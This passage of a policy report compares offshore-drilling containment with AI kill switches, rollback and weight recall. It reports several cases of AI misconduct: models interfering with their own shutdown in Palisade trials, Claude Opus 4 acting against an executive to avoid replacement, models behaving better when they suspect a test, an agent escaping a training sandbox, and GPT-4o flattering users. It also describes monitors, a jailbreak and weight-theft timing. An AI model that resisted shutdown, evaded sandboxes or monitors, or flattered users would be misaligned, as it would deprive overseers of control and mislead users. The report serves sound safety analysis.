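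This is small compared with the cost of a disaster. BP says Macondo cost it more than $60 billion. If an early cap had saved only half of that, the initial $1 billion would have been worth spending even if the chance of such a blowout was one in 30.

Federal economists estimated in September 2010 that the moratorium on deepwater drilling would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 Gulf Coast jobs. After it ended, companies waited more than four months for the first new deepwater permit. Much of this disruption was a one-time result of companies having no containment equipment when the emergency came.

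### The industry's objections and later changes

The industry fought harder over the Well Control Rule, which BSEE proposed in April 2015 and finalized a year later. In a joint letter, the American Petroleum Institute (2015) and six other trade associations argued that the proposal was too prescriptive, that BSEE had underestimated its cost, and that parts of it would make drilling more dangerous. They said its subsea containment requirements, among others, went beyond global industry standards.

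Drillers need mud heavy enough to hold back the oil but not so heavy that it cracks the rock. BSEE proposed keeping the mud at least half a pound per gallon below the weight that would crack the rock. The associations examined 175 wells drilled since June 2010 without a significant loss of control and found that the proposed margin would have ruled out 63% of them as originally designed. They also feared that requiring checks by BSEE-approved inspectors before BSEE had approved any could amount to another moratorium.

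The 63% figure is less damning than it looks because it includes wells that would have needed a different design as well as any that companies could not have drilled at all. A record of 175 wells without a serious incident is also weak evidence about very rare disasters, since the Deepwater Horizon had a good inspection record before its disaster. Still, the associations had a fair point that a single number would not suit every well, and BSEE partly accepted it. The final rule kept the half-pound margin as the default but let operators justify a smaller one for a particular well. BSEE also gave operators more time before they would need the approved inspectors.

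The 2019 revision made further concessions to the industry. According to the National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023), it gave operators more flexibility to request exceptions to the drilling margin and to the requirement to monitor wells from shore. The 2023 revision tightened some blowout preventer requirements, and the one proposed in February 2026 would ease some paperwork and deadlines again.

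The duty to have containment equipment in the Gulf has stayed in place through all of this. One likely reason is that companies had already paid for the stacks by 2016, so keeping the requirement cost them little, while a strict drilling margin could affect the design of every new well. Containment is still expensive in the Arctic, where an operator would have to bring in its own ships and a second rig, and the government is proposing to loosen the requirement there.

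### Whether containment distracts from prevention

Money and attention spent on capping blowouts might leave less for preventing them. A company with a capping stack on call might also feel safer than it should. This is a serious worry because only prevention could have saved the 11 workers who died at Macondo.

Some evidence suggests that prevention got less than it needed. Macondo inspired several new designs for blowout preventers, but ten years later nobody had tested any of them on a working rig, the Journal of Petroleum Technology reported in 2020. An engineer at one company said that liking his design was very different from spending money on it. However, the inventors blamed weak demand and a market that had just collapsed, not spending on capping stacks, and drilling companies might not have bought the new preventers even if the stacks had never existed.

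Work on prevention also increased while companies were building the caps. The research center of National Oilwell Varco, a large maker of blowout preventers, grew from about 12 people to 60 in 18 months, and its engineers were running 40 tests a week by 2013, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. The American Petroleum Institute adopted or updated more than 250 safety standards after the spill, according to the National Academies. Interior also required companies to adopt formal safety management systems. The National Academies considered this potentially the most significant reform, although companies' commitment to the systems remained uneven.

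Spending on containment may still have distracted from prevention, which might have improved even faster without it. But Interior's pressure check helped prevention in at least a dozen cases, because operators that had to show a cap could close their well designed a stronger one.

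## Kill switches: stopping a model that is running

To stop a model, an AI developer might end one user's session, refuse every request the model receives, or ask a cloud company to disconnect a data center. No single machine does this job, unlike in offshore drilling, where an operator can name the capping stack it would use to seal a blown-out well and the port it would come from.

### What counts as a kill switch

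Heavy industry has used kill switches for decades. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues note that safety systems at refineries and chemical plants halt the process when conditions become hazardous. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, but that for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

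An AI kill switch can stop a model from running, so that it produces no output, or only from acting. A model acts when software connected to it uses its output to do something, such as send an email or change a file. A model disconnected from an email system can still answer questions.

A kill switch also has to work quickly, but there is no agreed time limit, and a sensible one depends on how fast the harm grows. Ten minutes may be fast enough for a chatbot giving one person bad advice but far too slow for an agent copying a company's files.

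Lawmakers have not yet decided what a kill switch should stop. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) call this "dangerously unclear" in the current proposals. So many mechanisms count as kill switches that a developer could satisfy a loosely worded law with a button that suspends customers' accounts. That button would not stop a model misbehaving in the developer's own research, where both of OpenAI's serious incidents in 2026 began.

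### Who holds the switches

The levels into which Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues sort the possible switches are only a rough guide to how the technology fits together, but they make it easier to see who would have to act. These are examples of what a switch could do at each level, and who would probably control it:

| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who probably controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
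| User accounts | End one session | Suspend a whole company's account | The developer, or the cloud company that sells access |
| Software around the model | Disable one tool | Block every agent that uses a particular program | The developer, or the business running the agent |
| Inference service | Refuse one job's requests | Refuse all requests to the model | Whoever runs the servers |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut the connections between many addresses | Network operators and data center owners |
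| Chips and data centers | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data center | The data center's operator |
| Electricity | Cut power to one rack of machines | Cut a site off from the grid | The data center's operator, or the electricity company |

Switches close to the user tend to do the least collateral damage. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from MuleSoft, which is part of the software company Salesforce. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs, such as access keys. MuleSoft says the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it, but such a switch can block only credentials that the operator manages.

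An operator can block a network address within moments. But a determined user can move to another address, and the block may also cut off innocent people who shared the old one.

Disconnecting a data center is much more disruptive, because the same building may serve other models and other companies' websites. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a less drastic option, which is to limit the connections between chips. The largest models run on many chips that constantly exchange data, so slower connections would slow a model down while the machines stayed on.

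Some researchers would build the switch into the chip. Under a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a specialized AI chip would work only with a license key that its manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed. Nitzberg suggested a faster version to Hall, in which each chip must receive a message every minute or stop working. Nobody would have to find a chip to shut it down, because it would stop by default. But a fault in the licensing system could halt every chip that relied on it, including chips doing harmless or essential work. Versions of the technology already exist. Scribner reports CNAS's view that they would need hardening against people trying to get around them and that countries would have to coordinate to put them in all cutting-edge AI chips.

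Governments would struggle to stop a running model by cutting off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power fast enough. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Cutting the grid connection might not work anyway, because on-site backup power kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. The owner of a data center can shut down its machines and generators without these difficulties, so in practice a government would depend heavily on the owner's cooperation.

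### Measures short of a shutdown

Many failures need a smaller response than a shutdown. Throttling limits how many requests a user or agent can make in a given time, which slows the harm while people investigate. Blocking an account stops one customer, though they may be able to open another. Developers can also disable a tool or capability, such as internet access, while keeping the model available to everyone. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to throttle and suspend their systems as well as shut them down.

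After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI partially paused inference with frontier models in its research clusters. The pause covered runs that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the paused workloads one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. In mid-August, a significant number of the workloads involving Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, were still paused.

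Selective pauses like this require good records. To stop only the runs with internet tools, a company has to know which runs have them, and a mistake in its records could leave a dangerous run going. The company can also easily misjudge which part of a system is at fault. If a model is misusing email to pursue a goal nobody gave it, taking away its email access leaves it free to pursue the same goal with its other tools.

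The argument for these smaller switches is that people are more likely to use them. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt day-to-day work around the world and advises organizations to plan for one. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall that companies' incentives are "just not aligned" with using a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because shutting down a system costs them business. An employee who suspects a problem will find it easier to suspend one agent than to take a product away from millions of customers.

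### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its kill switches, the halt in its Control Room system, takes 35 seconds. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how it works.

A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a possible problem, it can raise an alert or pause the job directly, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests inference, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The halt can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because part of the system uses a temporary record of permissions that can take that long to update. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

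The halt applies to research: reinforcement learning, evaluations, agents working through tasks, and data processing. By November it covered all of OpenAI's research jobs using frontier models, and the company was extending it to other research.

The 35-second figure does not apply to models that OpenAI serves to customers. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says those services have a more centralized design and their own arrangements for taking a model offline. Those arrangements may well be as fast or faster, but the 35-second figure is not evidence of that.

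Deciding to halt a job can take far longer than halting it. When OpenAI's monitoring raises its most serious alert, staff have up to 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. That is more than 50 times as long as the halt takes, so if staff used the full half hour, making the halt immediate would barely reduce the total delay.

If 10,000 agents, the number OpenAI assigned to the Navier–Stokes problem, all kept working for the full 35 seconds after a shutdown order, they would do about 97 hours of combined work. Most of it would probably be harmless, but a few agents could still delete a database or send out stolen files in that time.

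If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the inference software refuses all requests that depend on it until the service returns. This is particularly useful because attacking the switch stops the model, but an ordinary technical fault stops the research too. OpenAI can probably tolerate that in a laboratory. A company serving hospitals or banks might hesitate to let a fault in its shutdown system take down the whole service.

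An incident seven weeks before the announcement shows why a kill switch needs testing. On September 20, an agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the network controls and began sending questions to an outside chatbot, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within minutes. The training run should have stopped automatically, but it continued for roughly two and a half hours until staff shut it down. OpenAI now has an automatic stop for any training job that its monitors catch reaching the internet, 日本時事新聞 reports. After the automatic stop failed in September, having such a mechanism is weak evidence that it works. A record of how often it had worked in realistic trials would be much better evidence.

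According to Scribner, Anthropic has put more effort into testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than into automatic shutdown. Its system can also delay a risky action and alert a person. This is a narrow kill switch, with the advantage that it works before the action takes effect.

### How far a switch reaches

A model is easiest to stop when it runs only on its developer's own servers. Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and could be as simple as unplugging a cable. A popular model is slightly harder to stop, because companies spread such models across data centers designed to keep the service going when one part fails. Switching off one site could send its users to another. A developer can avoid this by making every server check a common list of permissions, much as Control Room does for research. The developer can also test the whole arrangement,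 since it needs nobody else's help.

A developer may still be able to stop a model that has escaped its sandbox. The agent in September had reached the internet, but it was still running on computers OpenAI controlled, so ending the training run was enough to stop it.

A model is harder to stop when several cloud companies also serve it, because the shutdown is complete only when the last company has acted. Suppose four companies each have a 90% chance of stopping the model within an hour of being asked. If those chances are independent, the chance that all four stop it within the hour is only about 66%. The developer could improve the odds by agreeing with each company in advance on whom to call, what proof of authority that person will require from the caller, and how to confirm that the model has stopped. A shutdown test involving only the developer would not reveal weaknesses in these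 arrangements.

Stopping a model is more complicated when a company buys software with somebody else's model inside it. TechTarget reports that some customers already ask AI vendors to write kill-switch-like abilities into their contracts. Without such terms, a customer could discover during an emergency that it has to turn off its accounting system to turn off the AI.

An agent working on a customer's machines needs at least two kill switches. The developer can refuse to run the model, but only the customer, or a company managing the customer's systems, can end the programs the agent has started on those machines and cancel its credentials. The customer may also need to disable the agent's harness, the software that passes a model's instructions to its tools, because some harnesses can work with models from several developers and might continue with another model after losing their usual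 one.

Stopping such an agent abruptly can also be dangerous. If it is halfway through moving a company's customer records from one database to another, an instant halt could leave both incomplete. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that a kill switch should be "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate and safely degrade a system. For an agent, that might mean blocking new tasks immediately but allowing a short, closely supervised routine to undo the unfinished one. The routine should not depend on the judgment of the model that misbehaved.

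A copy of a model is hardest to stop when nobody knows which computers it is running on. The developer's switches do not reach it, a network operator does not know which address to block, and an electricity company does not know which building to cut off. Colgan and colleagues therefore see a power shutdown as most useful for a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, and they list failure to locate the system among the main ways a shutdown order could fail.

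Licensed chips might help here, since a chip would stop unless somebody kept renewing its license. They would not help if the copy were running on hijacked machines whose owner, unaware of the hijacking, kept renewing the licenses. Vermeer has also explored the speculative idea of "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue system. He considers a worldwide shutdown almost impossible, though he thinks local measures could be enough for the kinds of incidents seen so far.

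A developer could therefore demonstrate a convincing kill switch for its own servers and a reasonably good one for its cloud partners. For an agent on customers' machines, it could demonstrate only the part of the shutdown that it controls. It could not show before release that it would be able to stop an unidentified copy.

### Whether a model might interfere

These cases assume that the model does nothing to prevent its own shutdown, which experiments since 2025 give some reason to doubt. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that a shutdown would come before they finished. In an early round, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

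The group eventually ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The results varied greatly by model and by the wording of the instructions. Some models interfered in as many as 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

Researchers disagree about what this means. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the models interfered because it was unclear which of their instructions took priority. The models had been told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the two researchers explicitly told the models that the shutdown took precedence, the models they tested stopped interfering. On this view, the experiments showed models pursuing a task too persistently and gave no sign of a desire to survive. Palisade also tried clearer instructions and found that they reduced the interference,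 but some models continued to interfere.

The right remedy depends on why a model resists shutdown. Confusion about priorities calls for clearer instructions and better training, but a model that valued its own survival might ignore both. The reason matters less in an emergency, because a model that disables its off switch in a mistaken effort to finish its task is just as hard to stop as one protecting itself.

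It is hard to know how often models would interfere with shutdown in real use. The trials were artificial and gave the model access to the shutdown mechanism, which a careful engineer would avoid. But models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In a related 2025 experiment, Anthropic placed models in a fictional company that planned to replace them and recorded how often they took harmful action against an executive. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55% of the trials where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. Bengio and colleagues found that models now recognize tests more often, so a low rate of interference in the laboratory is only modestly reassuring.

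Developers should put the switch where the model cannot alter it. Control Room partly does this, because the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and the model cannot influence the check. This protection works only if the model cannot get through the barrier between it and the rest of the company's systems, and OpenAI's models got through such barriers in July and September. A convincing test of a kill switch would therefore include telling a capable model, inside a well-guarded sandbox, to defeat it.

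## Rollback: returning users to an earlier model

Rollback replaces a faulty model with an earlier version, whereas halting the model leaves users with nothing. A patch keeps the faulty model but changes it or the software around it, for example by adding a filter or rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives along with each user's messages). Patches are usually quicker, but nobody knows at first how well a new one works. An earlier model has a track record, so its developer already knows many of its faults.

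To roll back, a developer needs the old weights and enough computers to run them for everyone who was using the new model. It also needs safeguards that suit the old model. Filters tuned to the new model may miss things in the old one, and attackers may have found new ways around the old model's defenses since it was last in wide use.

Customers' software must also work with the older version. A company that has adapted its code, budget and contracts to one model may have to adapt them again to switch, even to another model from the same company. For example, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much per unit of text as Claude Opus 5, and customers cannot use Fable 5 under an agreement that Anthropic will store none of their data.

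### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had begun releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

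Users quickly noticed the problem, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it started returning everyone to the previous version of GPT-4o.

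The rollback took about 24 hours, which OpenAI attributed to keeping the service stable and avoiding new problems. A careful rollback could take that long if, for example, a developer with no spare computers reloads a tenth of its servers at a time so that the rest can keep answering users. If each batch takes two hours to reload and check, the whole job takes 20 hours.

The fault came from training changes that had each looked beneficial. One change added a score to reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

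OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The update did well on most automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' impressions. It later admitted that this was a mistake and promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a release.

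Prevention failed, but rollback ended the problem about two days after OpenAI recognized it. Conditions were favorable for a rollback. The same people had been using the previous version only days earlier, so few could have come to rely on anything specific to the update. Flattery is also easy for users to spot, whereas an update that made a model slightly worse at finding security flaws might have gone unnoticed for months.

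### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in a single evening. It had released them on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

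Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by 10 p.m., Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI*. Officials had already given the company a 90-minute deadline that day, which set off frantic calls with the White House. Some of the nearly five hours between the order and the shutdown was therefore probably spent arguing and deciding, and Anthropic may be able to shut off a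 model much faster.

Cloud companies had to act too. Amazon Web Services told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a notice copied by the outage-tracking site IsDown in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Restoring access through cloud companies took longer than restoring it directly. When Anthropic returned Fable 5 to its own products on July 1, it promised customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft only that their access would follow as quickly as possible.

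Anthropic's other models kept running, and the natural replacement was Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable. Opus 4.8 was already answering the questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked, which Anthropic said at launch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. At Cosmic, which sells software for running websites, customers' AI agents switched to Opus 4.8 automatically, according to the company's article *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026).

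The withdrawal worked as a rollback for those customers, but it was closer to a halt for anyone who needed something only the new models could do. In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, a note from the research firm Gartner, Mesaglio, D'Hoinne and colleagues (2026) warned that such work might have to "fail back" to people. They judged the immediate disruption limited, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days.

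The replacement was not entirely reliable. Errors on Opus 4.8 rose 73 minutes after Anthropic posted its notice of the suspension, according to IsDown (2026). The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reported elevated errors on several Claude models at once on June 23. Opus 4.8 had been having similar trouble before the withdrawal. Among Anthropic's incident reports, *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes a 43-minute episode on June 6, and *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes a 42-minute episode on June 17. Extra traffic from users of the withdrawn models may have made things worse, though this record doesn't establish that it did. The errors still suggest that a developer should check how much traffic the older model can take before relying on it.

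Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a newly trained filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Cosmic left its customers' agents on Opus 4.8 unless the customers switched them back, and it still recommended the older model for most work. Many users evidently found the rollback of nearly three weeks tolerable.

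### What an earlier model cannot fix

Rolling back an AI model replaces it with an earlier one but, unlike a database rollback, does not undo what the model has already done. If OpenAI had rolled back the models the morning after they hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face would still have had to work out what they had read, copied and changed.

More ordinary mistakes have the same problem. If a company's agent edits 2,000 customer records a day and is rolled back after four days, the company has 8,000 records to check. If it cannot tell the agent's edits from its employees', it has to check theirs too. Mesaglio and colleagues recommend recording which model and version produced each piece of AI-generated data, which would narrow the search. Some actions, such as sending an email or publishing a trade secret, cannot be undone even with perfect records.

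Customized versions also complicate rollback. Many businesses fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Each fine-tuned version has its own altered weights, or a set of adjustments that fits only the model it came from. Replacing the original for ordinary users therefore leaves the customized copies unchanged, probably with the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues list retracting particular fine-tuned versions as an option for developers. To do that, a developer needs a list of every version derived from the faulty model. Each customer then has to repeat the fine-tuning on the older model and test the result, which could take far longer than the rollback.

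The earlier model may also have the flaw that prompted the rollback. Anthropic tested several other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, the model its customers were falling back on, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

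If that is right, moving users from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 did almost nothing about the specific behavior that alarmed the government. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities. A better argument for the withdrawal is that a jailbreak of a more capable model might later expose abilities that the older one lacks. That would justify rolling back as a precaution while people investigated how far the jailbreak went, but it would not make the older model safe against the technique already found.

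A developer should run the failing test on the earlier model before sending everyone back to it. If that model also fails, the developer must choose between going back further, patching and halting. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer might withdraw several versions at once when it is unclear whether returning to the previous one would solve the problem.

### Why dependence makes rollback costlier

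The best-known withdrawals were all of models or updates only days old. O'Brien and colleagues cite two early examples, Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Meta's science model Galactica, which the companies withdrew before other businesses had built much on them.

| Model or update | Time from release to withdrawal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | 16 hours | Toxic messages |
| Galactica, 2022 | 3 days | False statements |
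| GPT-4o update, 2025 | About 4 days | Flattery |
| Fable 5, 2026 | 3 days | Export controls, after a jailbreak |

These cases provide little evidence of how a company would cope with losing a model it had used for a year. By then it might have written software that depends on the model's particular behavior and started using the model for more sensitive work. Employees who once did the work by hand might have left or be out of practice.

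Rolling back a model costs more as more businesses come to depend on it. Suppose a rollback costs each of these businesses $1,000 an hour and recovery takes 24 hours. With 100 such businesses in the first week, the total is $2.4 million. With 10,000 a year later, it is $240 million. If the developer expects the flaw to cause $50 million of harm, rolling back is clearly worthwhile in the first week but hard to justify after a year.

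The expected harm may also grow as more people use the model. But a developer that withdraws a model faces angry customers at once, while much of the harm from keeping it available may fall on people who aren't its customers, and may never happen. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as people depend on them more, especially if they would lose customers to less cautious competitors.

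The earlier model may also have been retired by then. On June 15, 2026, three days into the suspension, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, both little more than a year old. Programs still calling them would get an error, with no automatic fallback, according to the newsletter Claude Marketplaces (2026). Retiring old models is reasonable, since they occupy computers that newer ones could use. A developer can keep a retired model's weights, but it would have to find computers to run the model and recheck its safeguards before users could return to it.

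Rollback is therefore easiest to demonstrate just before a new model's release, when everyone is still using the old one. Success then would be good evidence that rollback would work in the first few weeks after release, but much weaker evidence that it would work a year later, unless the developer repeated the demonstration.

### Backup arrangements

Backup arrangements can make a late rollback affordable. In the example above, if every business had a replacement ready that prevented 90% of its losses, the cost of rolling back after a year would fall from $240 million to $24 million, and the rollback would be worthwhile again.

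The developer can do part of this by keeping the previous model in service for some customers, so that it stays in working order, and by reserving enough computers to expand that service. Much of this capacity would sit idle, like the ships that oil companies keep on standby. O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to agree on fallbacks with customers and write them into contracts. Where an interruption could endanger people, the customer might keep access to the new model while everyone else loses it, or switch to the previous model, to ordinary software or to human operators.

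Keeping access for trusted customers is the least disruptive of these, but it can fail. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which attackers trick a company's model into giving dangerous answers. The company considers keeping the model available to approved customers but rejects this because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts. It withdraws the model completely and helps customers with safety-critical work switch first.

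Customers also need to prepare for a rollback. Gartner's analysts advise them not to accept a vendor's automatic replacement for every task. A business might let an older model summarize meetings but pause an agent that handles payments until someone has tested it with that model. The business also needs to check its security settings, which it may have changed when it upgraded. Mesaglio and colleagues also recommend keeping some employees able to do critical work without the model.

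IANS Research's *Fable and Mythos Return, Industry Questions Remain* (2026) recommends that companies use several models and include model suspensions in their exercises for disruptions. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* (2026) calls reliance on a single model "a fatal liability" and tells companies to pay for at least a minimal backup now. "Fatal" seems too strong for June, when the withdrawn models were three days old and most work could move to another model. It would be more accurate for a hospital that had run its admissions on one model for two years.

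A second supplier protects against the loss of one company's model, but not against a flaw that both companies' models share. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Rival services could run short of capacity if thousands of businesses switched to them at once. Ordinary software and trained staff avoid both problems, though they are slower and cost money to maintain.

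For a few uses, no backup may be good enough. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, where limiting AI's role from the start could be safer than planning for its failure.

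## Recalling model weights after they have spread

Rolling back a faulty model does not affect copies of its weights that others hold. To deal with those copies, a developer would need weight recall, a way to recover, delete or disable them.

### Why weights are unlike cars and drugs

A carmaker that discovers faulty brakes can reach the owners of most affected cars, because registration records link each car's identification number to its owner. Owners generally come in for the free repair because they don't want to crash. Once a mechanic has replaced the brakes, the car is safe. Drug companies similarly trace medicines by batch number, and a pharmacy that returns a contaminated batch has none of it left to sell.

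Model weights can lack all of these features. A copy has no serial number unless somebody adds one, and its holder can duplicate it without telling anyone. Someone using a model to write malware does not want a safer version. A holder who hands over one copy may have kept another.

Because weights are easy to copy, a nearly complete recall may achieve very little. A carmaker that repairs 90% of its faulty cars has removed about 90% of the danger, but if 90% of the people holding a model delete it, the other 10% can replace every lost copy. If 1,000 people each hold a copy, and each has an independent 99% chance of deleting it when asked, the chance that all of them do so is about 1 in 23,000.

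An incomplete recall still makes a model harder to find, which will stop some people from misusing it. How much more a developer can hope for depends on where the weights are:

| Who holds the weights | Can the developer trace the copies? | Do the holders want to cooperate? | Would anyone know that no copy remained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | Yes, with good records | Yes | Nearly, after an inspection |
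| Cloud partners | Mostly, through contracts and logs | Usually | Only by relying on the partners' records |
| A thief | Rarely | No | No |
| Anyone who downloaded them | Only some public copies | Some do | No |

### Weights that only the developer holds

A developer that has never shared its weights can delete them without asking anyone, but it has to find every copy. Developers regularly save a model's weights during training, and the last version saved before the final one may be almost as capable. There may also be backups, compressed versions and copies that researchers have fine-tuned. An outside inspector could compare the company's storage with its inventory, but that would not rule out a copy on an employee's private drive.

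The developer might have good reason to keep one copy of the weights in secure storage, and a sensible recall rule would allow it, since investigators will want to study what went wrong.

Even deleting every copy of a model's weights would not remove the models that other developers have already trained on its outputs, a practice called distillation, because those models have their own weights. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that China-based companies are distilling American frontier models, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*.

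### Weights lodged with cloud partners

A cloud company that hosts a model probably keeps copies in several data centers. The developer's contract can require the company to delete them on request, and the company has a strong reason to comply if it wants to host the next model. It would prove the deletion with logs, a signed statement and perhaps an audit. Of the cases where someone else holds the weights, this is the closest to a drug recall.

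Deleting the weights goes further than the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, when Amazon only had to block customers' access to the model. If Amazon had also been required to delete the weights, Anthropic would have had to supply them again before Amazon could restore the service.

Encryption could make recall much more reliable. A developer would give its partner only encrypted weights and keep control of the key. The developer could then disable every encrypted copy at once, including forgotten backups, by withholding the key. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who can read the chip's memory may be able to take a usable copy. *AI Security Priorities* discusses hardware that would protect the weights against such theft. The same hardware could let outsiders verify a developer's commitments about where a model runs and who can use it.

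Nobody has yet shown that this kind of encryption works at the scale of a frontier model, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organization Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Until somebody does, a developer relies mostly on its partners' honesty and record-keeping.

### Stolen weights

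Bengio and colleagues found that no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief could remove the model's safeguards and would not have a developer's reputation, customers or legal duties to worry about.

Whether stolen weights can be recovered depends on who took them. Police might seize a dishonest employee's computer, and a court might order a rival company to delete its copy, but neither could reach a foreign intelligence service. Even a cooperative thief could not prove that no other copy existed.

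The developer might not learn of the theft. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a government would gain little by selling access to a stolen model, because it probably couldn't match the original developer's prices. The stolen model might therefore never appear where the developer would notice it.

The best time to contain a theft of model weights is while it is happening, because the files are very large and take time to copy. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, the same theft takes about 22 hours, which gives security staff most of a day to notice and cut the connection. A thief with half the file cannot simply run half the model, but a small gap is less of an obstacle. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model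 Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions of a model, at least when the model is small.

A developer could show before release that it can interrupt a theft of its model weights. It could hire a team to smuggle out a dummy file as large as the real weights, then measure how much had left before somebody stopped the transfer. This test would provide much better evidence of containment than a promise to recover stolen weights.

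### Weights published for download

OpenAI could return everyone to an older version of GPT-4o in a day because it ran the model itself. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. People were downloading it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to take those copies back. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) draws a similar contrast with Anthropic's worldwide withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

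The developer also cannot monitor how a downloaded copy is used, detect unusual activity or investigate abuse, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

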